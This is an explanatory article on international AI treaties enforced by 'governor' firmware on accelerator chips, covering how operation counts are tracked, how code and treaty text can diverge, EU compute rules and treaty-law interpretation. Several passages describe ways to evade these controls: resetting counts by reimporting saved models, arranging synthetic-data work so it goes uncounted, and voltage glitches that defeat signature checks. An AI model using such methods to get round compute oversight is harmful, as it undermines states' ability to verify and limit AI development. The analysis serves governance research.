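# When an AI treaty and the chip code that enforces it disagree, which one governs?

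## What is a chip governor, and what does it mean for text or code to govern?

A chip governor is a small protected processor, on or beside an AI chip, that checks the chip's work against a set of agreed rules. Researchers have proposed it as a way to enforce international agreements on artificial intelligence. States would negotiate limits in words, and engineers would turn those limits into software that runs on the chips. The software would report violations to the other parties or stop the forbidden work. No such agreement exists yet, but the idea raises a legal problem because the treaty and the software are separate texts, written by different people in different languages, and they will sometimes disagree.

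### What the governor adds to a chip

Developers train large AI models on accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100, which are processors that carry out huge numbers of simple arithmetic operations in parallel. Training one leading model can occupy thousands of these chips for months, and the amount of computation is usually measured by the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) give two reasons for attaching rules to accelerators: developers need a great many of them, and their supply chain runs through very few companies.

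That paper belongs to a three-part study of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, commissioned by the British research funder ARIA. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) outlines the design. The governor is a second, simpler processor, which the study calls the guarantee processor, sealed in an enclosure with the accelerator and its memory. It sits between the accelerator and the outside world and has access to all the data and instructions going in or out. It can encrypt what leaves the chip and sign statements with a private key, a secret number that lets other people check where a message came from.

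Governors on different chips can also exchange signed messages. This matters because a training run is spread across many chips, and measuring its size requires adding up their operations. If 10,000 chips share a run of 10²⁶ operations equally, each performs only 10²². The information that leaves the data centre can be as limited as a signed statement that a model took less than some number of FLOP, with no exact figure and no details of the method.

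The enclosure protects against tampering by the chip's owner, who may be a government and may want to cheat. Trying to open it wipes the secrets inside, including the signing key. A stricter version also blows microscopic fuses on the accelerator, which ruins it. According to Petrie and Aarne, an enclosure that merely shows signs of tampering is enough if states want honest reports about past use. If they want to enforce a promise about future use, the enclosure must disable the chip before an attacker can get round the rules.

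The governor's firmware, the low-level software on the device, determines how it behaves. Many devices already have secure boot, which lets them run only firmware with the manufacturer's cryptographic signature. A flexHEG governor would apply the same test, but the signature would come from the chip's owner alone or from a quorum of states. Petrie and colleagues also suggest an expiry date, so that the governor blocks the chip if its firmware has not been updated for three months, for example. The firmware may include a ruleset, meaning the executable rules that the governor applies. The ruleset is optional, and much depends on whether a treaty uses one.

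### Chips that report and chips that block

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, distinguish two kinds of agreement. In a verification-based agreement, states add governors to a significant share of their data-centre chips and use them to prove to each other that they are following agreed norms. The hardware does not prevent violations. A chip's user knows what each proof discloses and can decline to give it, but the other states will draw conclusions from the refusal and can retaliate by ordinary means, most obviously by ending their own restraint.

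In a ruleset-based agreement, the governors block the forbidden work. For example, a chip might stop any training run above a certain number of operations unless the model has passed specified safety checks. The governor accepts a new ruleset only if all the participating states, or a large fraction of them, have signed it, so a government that changes its mind cannot rewrite the rules on its own chips. A government that can make chips can still leave the agreement by producing new ones without governors, but that is slow, and the other states would have time to react.

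Suppose the treaty covers only AI training, but the governor misclassifies a weather service's long simulation as training. Such an error is plausible. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 mechanisms, Ansari (2026) notes that power readings alone cannot separate AI training from climate simulation, and that no published study gives their false-alarm rate. A governor with access to the chip's data should do better, though nobody has shown by how much.

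Under a verification-based agreement, the simulation triggers a report but keeps running. The weather service's government explains the simulation, may open its logs to inspectors, and waits to see whether the other states believe it. Under a ruleset-based agreement, the simulation stops, and the government has to do without its forecasts while it argues its case, even if its legal argument is excellent.

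The opposite error is harder to notice. If the software classes a forbidden training run as a weather simulation, a ruleset-based chip runs it. In a verification-based agreement, the governor signs a false certificate of compliance. The other states then have to find out about the run some other way, such as through a whistleblower or an intelligence service.

States might accept the harsher version because it lasts. Smaller states could rely on a powerful state's promise into the future, and there would be less need to track who owns which chip. Aarne and Petrie still expect verification-based agreements to be more stable, provided that they address the risks in question. Their worry about rulesets is that a state could secretly learn to defeat the governors and then refuse to sign any repair, while everyone else remains bound. This judgement relies on a deliberately simple model of a race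 between two blocs, so it is only limited evidence. They also see promise in mixed agreements that block a few dangerous kinds of training outright and require shared test results for other powerful models. The effect of a software error would then depend on which part of the agreement it affected.

### From treaty article to chip

A treaty article might read, "No Party shall permit the training of an AI model with more than 10²⁶ operations unless the model has passed the agreed safety tests." Diplomats can adopt this wording, but several groups of people have to translate it into code before a chip can execute it.

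A technical annex comes next. It is still part of the treaty text, and it has to define which chips count, what training is and which tests the parties mean. The annex may also set a limit that fails its purpose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, points out that proving a model stayed below X operations does not show that the limit of X serves the policy's purpose, which needs a separate analysis. A badly chosen limit is not in itself a conflict between text and code, because both may contain the same wrong number.

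Engineers then write a specification, which defines what the code must compute. It has to define exactly which signals the governor reads, how it adds up operations across thousands of chips, and what happens when one of those chips drops off the network. The annex will often not contain these details, so an engineer supplies them and is then doing legal interpretation, whether or not anyone involved thinks of it that way.

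Some treaty language cannot be turned into a specification that relies only on the chip's data. Petrie and colleagues give the example of searching a computer system for vulnerabilities. The computation looks the same whether the user means to repair the flaws or exploit them, so no such specification could ban only the searches meant for exploitation.

Programmers turn the specification into source code, and the errors at this step are ordinary bugs. Other low-level chip software gives some idea of how easily they get in. Sutter (2026), in *A Team of Researchers from Columbia and CertiK Introduce TensorLean*, describes a tool that uses mathematical proof to check GPU kernels, the small programs that accelerators run. The tool proved 83 of 149 kernel instances correct and exposed 38 bugs. Governor code would be different and have more reviewers, so those proportions can't be assumed to apply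 to it. Even a complete proof of this sort would show only that the code matches the specification, not that the specification matches the treaty.

Rival states could also each build a governor to the same specification. Aarne and Petrie describe a device that contains two such governors, one from each bloc, and locks if their outputs differ. This would catch a bug that only one team had made, though it would also stop the chip. It would not catch a mistake in the specification, because both teams would reproduce it.

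A compiler converts the source code into a binary, the machine instructions that the governor runs. Human reviewers mostly read the source code, while the chip checks the signatures on the binary, so somebody has to confirm that the binary came from that source code. A signature proves that the holders of certain keys approved this exact file, but not that the file does what the article requires.

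Finally, on the chip itself, a correct binary can still give a wrong verdict if its inputs are wrong. H100 chips already have counters that tally operations and memory traffic, but Ansari considers them weak evidence against a determined cheat because they are meant for debugging and firmware can access them. A physical attack can also defeat the signature check. On a device without the right protection, a voltage glitch timed to the check can make it pass when it should fail, and the device then runs a file that nobody approved. This is cheating rather than an honest mismatch between text and code, but the two may look much the same from outside the building.

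### Legal force and practical effect

To "govern" can mean to physically limit what someone can do or to set what they are allowed to do, and a lorry's speed governor shows the difference. If the governor holds the lorry to 90 kilometres an hour on a road where the law allows 100, the driver has a right to go faster but cannot use it. If the governor is set to 120, the driver can break the speed limit but still owes a fine for doing so.

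Any treaty with a ruleset has the same split between legal force, which concerns what a state must do, and practical effect, which concerns what the chip lets it do. A divergence is any case where the ruleset's result differs from what the treaty text, properly read, requires. Divergences come in two forms.

| | The ruleset allows the work | The ruleset stops the work |
|---|---|---|
| **The treaty text allows it** | No divergence | Over-blocking |
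| **The treaty text forbids it** | Under-blocking | No divergence |

The words "properly read" matter in that definition because no one can identify a divergence until someone has settled what the treaty means. Everyone may agree within a day that code with a plain bug is wrong. But if an article is ambiguous, one state will say that the chip is over-blocking and another that it is working exactly as the parties intended.

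Legal force also works much more slowly than practical effect. A chip applies its ruleset immediately, with no opportunity for argument, while a legal claim goes through diplomatic notes, meetings and possibly a tribunal. Even if the claim succeeds completely, the chip remains unchanged until enough states sign a corrected file.

"Code as law" is a slogan for the view that software regulates conduct much as legislation does, because it determines what people can do. This view describes practical effect, and it is plainly true of a chip that blocks forbidden work. A stronger version holds that whatever the code does is the agreement, regardless of what the parties wrote or meant. That is a claim about legal force, and nothing in the hardware can make it true.

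### What exists in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no treaty limits AI through code on chips, and no accelerator on the market contains a flexHEG governor. So far there are only proposals, some of the components, and a few laws and diplomatic statements on related subjects.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of the proposals. Six include some control in the hardware, such as a kill switch or a limit on how fast chips can exchange data, and four include verification mechanisms on the chip. The comparison covers technical feasibility but not legal questions.

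The components are at different stages of development. Secure boot and confidential computing are on the market. Confidential computing encrypts data while a chip works on it and can attest to the software in use. Tamper-resistant enclosures exist for small cryptographic devices, but in early 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted only four products with the top rating under the American FIPS-140 standard, and an AI accelerator gives off far more heat than those devices do. They also mention an existing flexHEG prototype, but it works from high-resolution power measurements and is still some way from a governor that monitors all of a chip's traffic.

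Ansari's survey finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as on-chip counting of operations and enforcement in hardware, are also the least mature, and cites an earlier assessment that on-chip mechanisms lacked working prototypes. By one estimate in the survey, development would take 18 months to 4 years, and the chips would take another 4 years to spread widely. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in governors would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones at the frontier of AI. Both estimates are rough. A retrofit, such as a replacement for the network card that carries a chip's traffic, could come sooner.

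The European Union's AI Act already attaches extra duties to general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It relies on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check, so the limit exists only in text. The United States may soon move in the other direction with the Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill that would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism". *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, under which the mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or just periodic on-site audits. Congress was still negotiating the bill in November as part of the annual defence act, with a final text due in December.

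Even the feasibility of tracking chips is disputed. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the chip industry's trade association called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", while Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's people privately told him they could do it. Nvidia has not confirmed his account. The bill is one country's export legislation, and it concerns where a chip is, which is much simpler to determine than what the chip is computing.

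Diplomacy on AI has not yet produced numerical commitments. After a summit in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. In November their leaders agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how that will work. Either commitment would be hard to turn into a specification.

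Researchers from both countries have begun work on the translation problem. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how goals for AI governance can become concrete claims that another state could check, and concludes that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey by a self-described non-expert, David (in Somerville) (2026) argues that until such methods are ready, a treaty to pause AI training would probably mean switching data centres off and relying on inspectors and satellites. On this view, verification tools would allow the data centres to be switched back on.

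## How can the code and the treaty text come apart?

The code and the treaty text can diverge because of a bug, an ambiguous article, a gap in the treaty, or a change in technology. The remedy depends on the cause, since a programmer can fix a bug but can't settle what the states meant by an ambiguous term such as "training".

### Causes and directions

A coding error is the simplest cause. The specification is right, everyone agrees on what it requires, and the code does something else.

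Sometimes the treaty text does not address a case. Suppose a laboratory trains two models, each below the limit, and then averages their weights (the numbers a model learns in training) to make a third. If the treaty has no rule on merged models, the engineer who writes the specification has to decide whether to count the two training runs together toward the limit.

A vague term does address the case, but it has no sharp boundary. "Training" clearly includes the months of computation that produce a new model and excludes answering a user's question. A system that adjusts its weights slightly after every conversation is somewhere in between, and reasonable people could disagree about whether it is training.

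States can also disagree in good faith about words that look precise. Each government may think its reading is obvious and not discover that the other side reads the words differently until a chip stops running.

Finally, new technology can fall outside the code's definition of training. Current training methods run data forward through a model and then run a correction backward to adjust the weights, so the code might recognise training by the backward step. If researchers found a method without that step, the treaty's word "training" would still cover it, but the code would miss it. If the treaty itself defined training by the backward step, the text and code would still agree, because neither would cover the new method.

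Each of these causes can produce an error in either direction.

| Cause | Under-blocking | Over-blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding error | The code loses a chip's earlier work when the chip restarts | The code counts the same work twice |
| Case the text never addressed | The code ignores one of the two runs behind a merged model, and the treaty's purpose requires both | The code adds both runs, and the treaty's purpose requires only one |
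| Vague term | The code treats a model's constant small adjustments as ordinary use | The code treats a brief adjustment during a safety test as training |
| Good-faith dispute | The code applies the looser reading, and the stricter one is correct | The code applies the stricter reading, and the looser one is correct |
| Outgrown definition | A new training method lacks the pattern that the code looks for | Ordinary use of models comes to include that pattern |

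Engineers have some control over whether the code is stricter or looser than the treaty. Petrie and Aarne describe automated checks that classify a job by its power use, its memory use and the traffic between chips. These checks look for typical patterns, so they will sometimes be wrong, and tuning them to miss fewer forbidden jobs makes them stop more lawful ones. A government that wants to cheat can keep altering a forbidden job until the check passes it. After a false alarm, the easiest way for a laboratory to prove its innocence is to reveal its work. Petrie and Aarne suggest that it could instead build a small, harmless job that sets off the same alarm, which would show that the check is faulty without revealing secrets.

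A stricter design runs only jobs that the developer has fully described in advance. This makes cheating harder, but it also rules out some ordinary models. In a mixture-of-experts model, the data determine which parts of the network each input passes through, so nobody can write out the exact sequence of operations beforehand. Unless the treaty bans such models, this design blocks jobs that the treaty allows.

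### How a group of chips would count its operations

A limit on operations is just a number, but it is difficult to put into code because no single chip handles the whole job. Petrie and Aarne sketch a method in which each governor keeps a log of all the work that could have influenced the data on its chip.

1. The operator switches each chip off and on again, which erases any stored data.
2. The governor gives itself a new session ID, a label for this period of work, and sets its own count to zero. The count then rises as the chip works.
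3. When the chip sends data to another chip, its governor attaches its entire log. The log lists every session ID that has contributed, with a separate count for each.
4. The receiving governor adds any session IDs that are new to it. If it already has an ID, it keeps whichever count is higher.

To find the total behind a piece of data, the governor adds up the counts in its log. Keeping the higher value works because each count can only rise, so the higher value is later and includes the lower one. A log for a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, far less than the gigabytes that chips routinely exchange. When data leaves the system, the governor can sign a certificate containing the full log, so anyone who later combines two batches of data can see which work they have in common.

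The method relies on further rules that a treaty article would probably not contain, such as one for data from outside. Without such a rule, a laboratory could save a half-trained model, bring it back as "new" data and restart the operation count from zero. To prevent this, the governor could require an auditor to vouch for incoming data or impose a waiting period. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a cap of 10²⁶ operations with a three-month wait. A laboratory that kept restarting from its own saved model could still reach 10²⁷, but only after ten restarts and at least 30 months. If the treaty forbids any model above 10²⁶, this is under-blocking, although it is slow. An honest laboratory that wants to train on a large batch of last week's news would also have to find an auditor or wait three months, even if the treaty has no rule about how old the data must be.

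Another rule covers data that a chip streams. The log goes out first, and the chip may keep computing while the rest of the data follows. The governor therefore adds an allowance for this extra work to the count in advance, and halts the stream if the chip exceeds the allowance. This can make the count slightly too high, though the error does not build up as data moves from chip to chip. The chip's count could therefore reach the legal limit when the run is still just under it.

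### A bug that stops lawful work

Step 3 requires a separate count for each source. A programmer might simplify this to a single running total, which would give the wrong answer.

Suppose the cap is 10²⁶ operations. Chip group A performs 6×10²⁵ and passes its data to group B. Group B performs 3×10²⁵ and passes the result back. Together they performed 9×10²⁵ operations, which is lawful. The table treats each group as one source, and its figures are in units of 10²⁵ operations.

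| Stage | Single running tally | Separate counts |
|---|---|---|
| A finishes its work | 6 | A: 6 |
| B receives A's data and does its own work | 6 + 3 = 9 | A: 6, B: 3 |
| A receives B's data | 6 + 9 = 15 | A: 6, B: 3 (total 9) |

With the single tally, A's governor adds the 9×10²⁵ that B reports to the 6×10²⁵ it has already recorded, even though B's figure includes A's work. The tally reaches 15×10²⁵, and the governor stops a job that is 10% below the cap. Petrie and Aarne give the same example on a smaller scale, where a single counter reads 5,000 operations instead of 3,000. This is why their design keeps the sources separate.

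Real training passes data back and forth repeatedly, so a single tally would soon be wrong by much more than this, and testers would almost certainly notice. A subtler version of the bug might survive testing. Petrie and Aarne suggest that, in a very large cluster, some chips could summarise the counts of whole groups to shorten the log. If a summary merges several sources into one figure, and some of the same work also arrives by another route, the receiving governor can't detect the overlap. The size of the error would depend on how a laboratory had connected its chips, so the error might appear in one country's data centres but not in another's.

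### Discarded data and the words "used to train a model"

Even when the code has no bugs, the parties can have a real dispute about what it should count. Suppose that the treaty sets a cap of 10²⁶ operations "used to train a model". A laboratory has an older model write practice problems with worked solutions, which are a form of synthetic data. It keeps the good ones, throws the rest away and trains a new model on what it kept. The work breaks down as follows:

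- the final training run takes 8.5×10²⁵ operations;
- generating the synthetic data that the laboratory kept took 1.2×10²⁵;
- generating the synthetic data that it discarded took 0.9×10²⁵.

The total is 1.06×10²⁶ with the discarded data and 9.7×10²⁵ without it, so the discarded data decides whether the model is over the cap.

Two governments can sensibly disagree about whether rejected samples were "used to train" a model. One argues that the laboratory used only the data it kept, because nobody trained anything on the rejected samples and the ordinary sense of the phrase leaves them out. The other replies that the selection made the data good. The laboratory could not have found the best samples without generating the others, so the work on all of them contributed to the model.

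The counter's total depends on how the laboratory arranges the work, so it does not settle the matter. Petrie and Aarne concede in a footnote that their method may miss work towards messages that a chip never sends, such as failed attempts at generating synthetic reasoning. But under the four steps, if each chip produces good and bad samples in turn, every good sample leaves with the chip's full count so far, which includes the work on the bad ones. The total comes to about 1.06×10²⁶, and the governor stops the run.

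Now suppose the laboratory gives the hardest problems to a separate group of chips, and every attempt fails. Those chips check their own output and send nothing on because none of it is worth keeping, so their counts never reach the chips that train the new model. The total on the training chips is 9.7×10²⁵, and the run continues.

The laboratory does the same amount of work in both cases and ends up with the same training data. If the treaty counts discarded data, the code under-blocks in the second arrangement. If the treaty doesn't count it, the code over-blocks in the first. A laboratory that understood this could deliberately lower its count by choosing the second arrangement, without breaking any rule in the ruleset.

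### How the European Commission counts

Regulators have already had to decide how to treat discarded data. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if it exceeds a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to calculate a model's total operations. The guidelines date from July 2025, and the rules on these models became enforceable a year later, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported.

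The European Commission takes the stricter view of discarded data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it should count the operations used to generate all 100, because they were needed to produce the 10. Under this rule, the laboratory in the example used 1.06×10²⁶ operations.

But the rule lets developers leave out the computation used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, since that data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. If the laboratory published its practice problems, its total could fall to 8.5×10²⁵ for the same model.

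The Commission also leaves out failed experiments in synthetic data generation whose results the developer discards, although it counts the rejects from a successful batch. A laboratory that abandons a whole batch of hard problems could plausibly describe them as rejects or as a failed experiment. The right description depends on what its researchers were trying to do, which a chip cannot work out from the operations.

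The Commission's rules and the flexHEG counter also differ on several other kinds of work.

| Work | European Commission | Petrie and Aarne's counter |
|---|---|---|
| Private synthetic data that the developer keeps | Counts | Counts |
| Rejects from a batch of private synthetic data | Counts | Counts if the same chip later sends on data that reaches the model |
| Failed experiments with synthetic data | Need not count | Counts on the same condition |
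| Training a parent model for distillation | Need not count | Counts if the parent's log comes with its output |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Need not count | Counts |

Distillation means training one model to imitate another, the parent. Suppose the parent took 9×10²⁵ operations to train and the new model takes 2×10²⁵, including those used to generate the parent's answers. The Commission would count 2×10²⁵. The counter tracks everything that could have influenced the data, so it would add the parent's training operations, for a total of 11×10²⁵. With a cap of 10²⁶, it would stop the run. If a treaty adopted the Commission's rules in its text and this counter in its code, distillation would cause over-blocking from the first day.

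Repeated calculations could have a similar effect. The Commission lets developers estimate the size of a run from the model's design, using the approximation

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the number of operations, P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of text in the training data. The 6 consists of about two operations per weight and token on the forward pass and four on the backward pass. To save memory, a laboratory can throw away intermediate results and repeat the forward pass when it needs them again. At most this adds two more operations, which makes 8 instead of 6. A run of 8.5×10²⁵ by the formula would then read about 1.13×10²⁶ on a counter that records what the chips actually do. Baker and colleagues outline options for this kind of accounting when operations are duplicated, but a treaty would still have to specify whether the duplicates count.

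Developers can also estimate the number of operations from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For example, 200,000 chip-hours at a peak of 300 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation comes to about 10²³ operations. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses both approaches and covers problems such as complex model designs and the need for standard methods.

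The Commission accepts any method if, in the developer's best judgement, the estimate is accurate to within 30%. An estimate of 9.7×10²⁵ would be acceptable if the true figure lay anywhere between about 6.8×10²⁵ and 12.6×10²⁵. This range includes both of the totals in the dispute over discarded data. The Commission can accept such a wide margin because crossing its threshold leads to paperwork and further assessment, and a developer can still argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk. A governor that blocks work, by contrast, needs a specific number at which to block it.

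Even these detailed rules do not settle the legal meaning of the AI Act. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission says the guidelines are not legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. The Commission's AI Office has since published another Q&A on the same rules. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those discussions fall short.

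The thresholds can change too. The Commission calls training computation an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, and it must adjust the 10²⁵ threshold when technology requires it. A separate threshold, which helps determine whether a model is general-purpose, rose from a proposed 10²² to 10²³ after a public consultation, as the law firm Slaughter and May noted in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Every such change would leave a chip out of date until it received a new ruleset.

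### Precise wording and new technology

An experiment with 450 people trained in law suggests that precise treaty wording has a drawback when technology changes, even though such wording seems the natural choice when engineers have to turn the treaty into code.

The participants came through national security law societies at five American law schools. They included advanced students and practising lawyers, and a third were not American. Each wrote a legal opinion for a contest with about $25,000 in prizes, and the median participant spent more than two hours on it. The imaginary case was set in 2039, under a treaty that limited each country to 1,000 "restricted" satellites. Participants had to decide whether a new satellite called XNS counted as restricted. If it did, the country that invented it would exceed its limit by launching it.

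The researcher varied three features of the case, each with two settings, which gave eight versions. Each participant received one at random.

- **Treaty wording:** The definition of a restricted satellite was either precise or looser. Where the precise text had "planetary barycenter", for example, the looser one had "gravitational centerpoint".
- **Technology:** XNS was either a modest advance on earlier satellites or something new, with an orbit that never quite repeats and depends on the combined gravity of the Earth, Sun and Moon.
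- **Client:** The participant advised either a neutral registration office or the government of the inventing country, which called XNS a top national priority.

When the treaty's wording was precise, participants readily restricted the familiar kind of satellite but were much more reluctant to restrict the new kind (an estimated effect of −4.8 on a seven-point scale of how confidently they applied the restriction). They typically argued that the treaty permitted the new satellite and that only a formal amendment could restrict it. When the wording was looser, participants tended to restrict both kinds.

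The client's interest made little difference to these conclusions (estimated effect −0.27, not statistically significant), but it did change the reasons people gave. Advisers to the neutral office relied more on the plain meaning of the words, while advisers to the government placed more weight on its credibility and legitimacy.

The researcher explains this by distinguishing general terms from vague ones. Most people would agree that a general term like "vehicle" covers cars, even in a rule written before cars existed. A vague term has unclear boundaries, so it supports opposite readings equally well. The explanation is plausible, but the looser treaty contained two general provisions and two vague ones, so the experiment did not test the two kinds of wording separately.

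These results bear only on a chip treaty's legal force. The participants interpreted text without seeing how software had classified the same case, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have deferred to it. They were also competing for a prize, with no real government's security at stake. Still, the results suggest a trade-off for drafters. If a treaty defines training precisely, the code can match it closely, but a new method may escape both. If the treaty uses a general term, lawyers are more likely to agree that it covers the new method, but the code will still check for the old one, which leads to more under-blocking.

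For example, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which has fewer than 350 words, bans the use in war of poisonous gases and "all analogous liquids, materials or devices". When the United States used powerful new tear gases in Vietnam, it held that the ban did not apply. Most of its allies would not support that view, and the United States eventually gave up most uses of tear gas in war.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, and its schedules list particular chemicals for closer control. The schedules did not include the Novichok nerve agents, which the Soviet Union had developed in secret. An amended list took effect more than two years after the March 2018 Novichok attack on the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England, but the general ban had covered Novichok the whole time. A ruleset on a chip would be more like the schedules, because a chip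 cannot detect intent.

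## What does treaty law say if the treaty is silent?

If a treaty doesn't specify whether its text or its code prevails, the text usually does. The code can still be evidence of what the states meant, and its weight depends on the legal status they gave it.

The main rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which entered into force in 1980. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article about designing AI agents to obey treaties, notes that the State Department has still described it as a codification of existing law. The convention's rules on interpretation also apply as customary international law, which binds states that never joined. No court has yet applied any of these rules to code on a chip, so what follows is partly argument by analogy.

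### The default rules

Under Article 26, a treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. If the treaty caps training runs at 10²⁶ operations, each state has to respect the cap. Installing the approved software does not by itself satisfy that obligation unless the treaty provides that it does.

Article 27 stops a state from using its internal law as an excuse for failing to perform a treaty. Suppose a government passes a regulation under which any run its governors allow is legal. A laboratory could rely on that regulation in the country's own courts, but the government could not rely on it against other states. A ruleset that several states have signed is not really internal law, so Article 27 does not cover it directly, but Article 26 leads to much the same result.

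Under the general rule of interpretation in Article 31, an interpreter gives the treaty's terms their ordinary meaning, in good faith, in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context includes the preamble, the annexes and any agreement that all the parties made in connection with the treaty's conclusion. The interpreter must also take account of later agreements between the parties about the treaty's meaning, and of later practice that shows such an agreement. If the parties meant a term to have a special meaning, that meaning applies.

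Under Article 32, an interpreter may consult supplementary material, such as records of the negotiations. This material can confirm the meaning reached under Article 31, or settle the meaning if that reading is ambiguous or absurd. A tribunal could use a draft specification in this way if the negotiators had it when they chose the treaty's wording.

Article 33 covers treaties written in several languages. Each authentic text has equal authority unless the parties have agreed that one prevails, and the interpreter presumes that the texts mean the same thing. If a difference remains after applying Articles 31 and 32, the interpreter adopts the meaning that best reconciles the texts in light of the treaty's object and purpose.

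### Mistakes in the treaty and mistakes in its wording

Article 48 allows a state to argue that an error invalidated its consent to a treaty. The error must concern a fact or situation that the state assumed to exist when the treaty was concluded and that was an essential basis of its consent. For example, a state might argue that it joined only because it believed governors could tell training from weather simulation. It loses the argument if it contributed to the error or had reason to suspect one, so a state whose engineers reviewed the code would often lose. A successful argument would release the state from the whole treaty, which is a drastic response to a bug.

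For a mistake in the wording, Article 79 provides a correction procedure. Most treaties with many parties have a depositary, a state or organisation that looks after the official text, and the procedure then works as follows:

1. The depositary notifies the states of the error and the proposed correction, and sets a time limit for objections.
2. If nobody objects in time, the depositary corrects the text, initials the change and sends the states a record of it.
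3. If a state objects, the depositary passes the objection on to the others, and the text stays as it is unless they can agree.

The same procedure applies when two language versions don't match and the states agree that they should match. States sometimes use a simpler procedure for technical treaties, where errors are common.

Article 79 would apply to a ruleset only if the ruleset were part of the treaty's text. Otherwise the states can simply sign a new file. If Article 79 does apply, the corrected text replaces the faulty one from the beginning, unless the states decide otherwise. But if the bug had stopped a lawful training run for three months, this legal correction would not restore the time the laboratory lost.

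Retroactive correction is more awkward when the code was too lenient. A run that complied with the old code could become unlawful after the fact, so the state that hosted it has good reason to object. That state could also deny any error and say the code reflects its own reading of the treaty. Article 79 doesn't resolve this dispute because it applies only when the states agree that there was an error.

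### Four legal characters for a ruleset

A ruleset could be a means of performing the treaty, an annex to it, another authentic text, or a later agreement about its meaning. The table shows what would likely govern in each case. A "plain bug" is an error that no reasonable reading of the treaty text could support.

| Legal character | Under-blocking | Over-blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Means of performance | The treaty text wins | The treaty text wins, but the chip stays blocked until the states sign a correction |
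| Annex | The treaty text wins against a plain bug; the code may settle a vague term | The same |
| Another authentic text | The treaty text wins against a plain bug; on a vague term, the treaty's purpose may favour the stricter treaty text | The treaty text wins against a plain bug; on a vague term, the purpose may favour the stricter code |
| Later agreement or practice | The treaty text wins against a plain bug; the code has weight on a vague term if all the states knowingly accepted its reading | The same |

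If the treaty is silent, the code is normally just a tool that states use to meet their obligation to respect the treaty's limit. If a chip loses its count on restarting and a laboratory trains a model with 1.3×10²⁶ operations, the run exceeds the cap even if the counter shows a lower total. If a double-counting bug stops a run at 9×10²⁵ operations, the run was lawful because it was still under the cap.

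But a state's right to continue the run may not include a right to bypass the governor. The treaty would probably contain a separate duty to leave governors in place, and a state that removed one would break that duty even if the governor was wrong. The state would instead have to ask the other states for a corrected ruleset. Good faith under Article 26 arguably requires them to consider the request seriously, but it sets no deadline for signing.

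States could instead attach the source code to the treaty as an annex. A tribunal would read the article and the code together and try to give effect to both. Annexes often supply detail that a general article leaves out, so the code could settle what a vague term means. Suppose the article refers only to "training" and the annexed code recognises training by its backward step. A state could argue that the parties meant "training" in that sense, and that a method without a backward step is therefore lawful. The same reasoning can also make the treaty stricter, for example if the annexed code deliberately counts discarded synthetic data.

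A plain bug would carry much less weight, even in an annex. Nobody could sensibly read a cap of 10²⁶ operations as a cap that falls whenever chips exchange data. But if the code is in an annex, every repair to it changes the treaty, so the states would need a quick way to amend the treaty.

### How tribunals reconcile texts that differ

A ruleset becomes another authentic text only if the treaty provides for it or the parties agree. The drafters of Article 33 had human languages in mind, but nothing obvious prevents states from giving a program the same status. Two cases show what a tribunal would then try to do.

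In 1930 Germany raised the Young Loan by selling bonds in several countries and currencies. A 1953 agreement on Germany's debts protected the bondholders against changes in exchange rates. If the rates moved by 5% or more, Germany had to recalculate its payments using the "least depreciated currency". The English word "depreciated" and its French equivalent could cover any loss of value relative to another currency, but the German word, *Abwertung*, usually means a formal devaluation by a government.

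Germany raised the value of the mark in 1961 and 1969. Five creditor states argued that the other currencies had therefore depreciated against the mark, so the bondholders should receive more. Germany replied that raising one currency does not devalue the others. The Arbitral Tribunal for the Agreement on German External Debts decided the dispute in *The Kingdom of Belgium, the French Republic, The Swiss Confederation* (1980), better known as the Young Loan arbitration. The agreement's three language versions had equal authority, and the tribunal refused to give the English one extra weight merely because the negotiators had drafted the clause in English. It looked for the meaning that best reconciled the three versions in light of the agreement's purpose, and decided for Germany by four votes to three.

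The LaGrand case came before the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court for disputes between states. In March 1999 the court ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to delay the execution of Walter LaGrand, a German national in Arizona, while the court considered a claim by Germany. Arizona executed him the same day. The court then had to decide whether such orders are binding.

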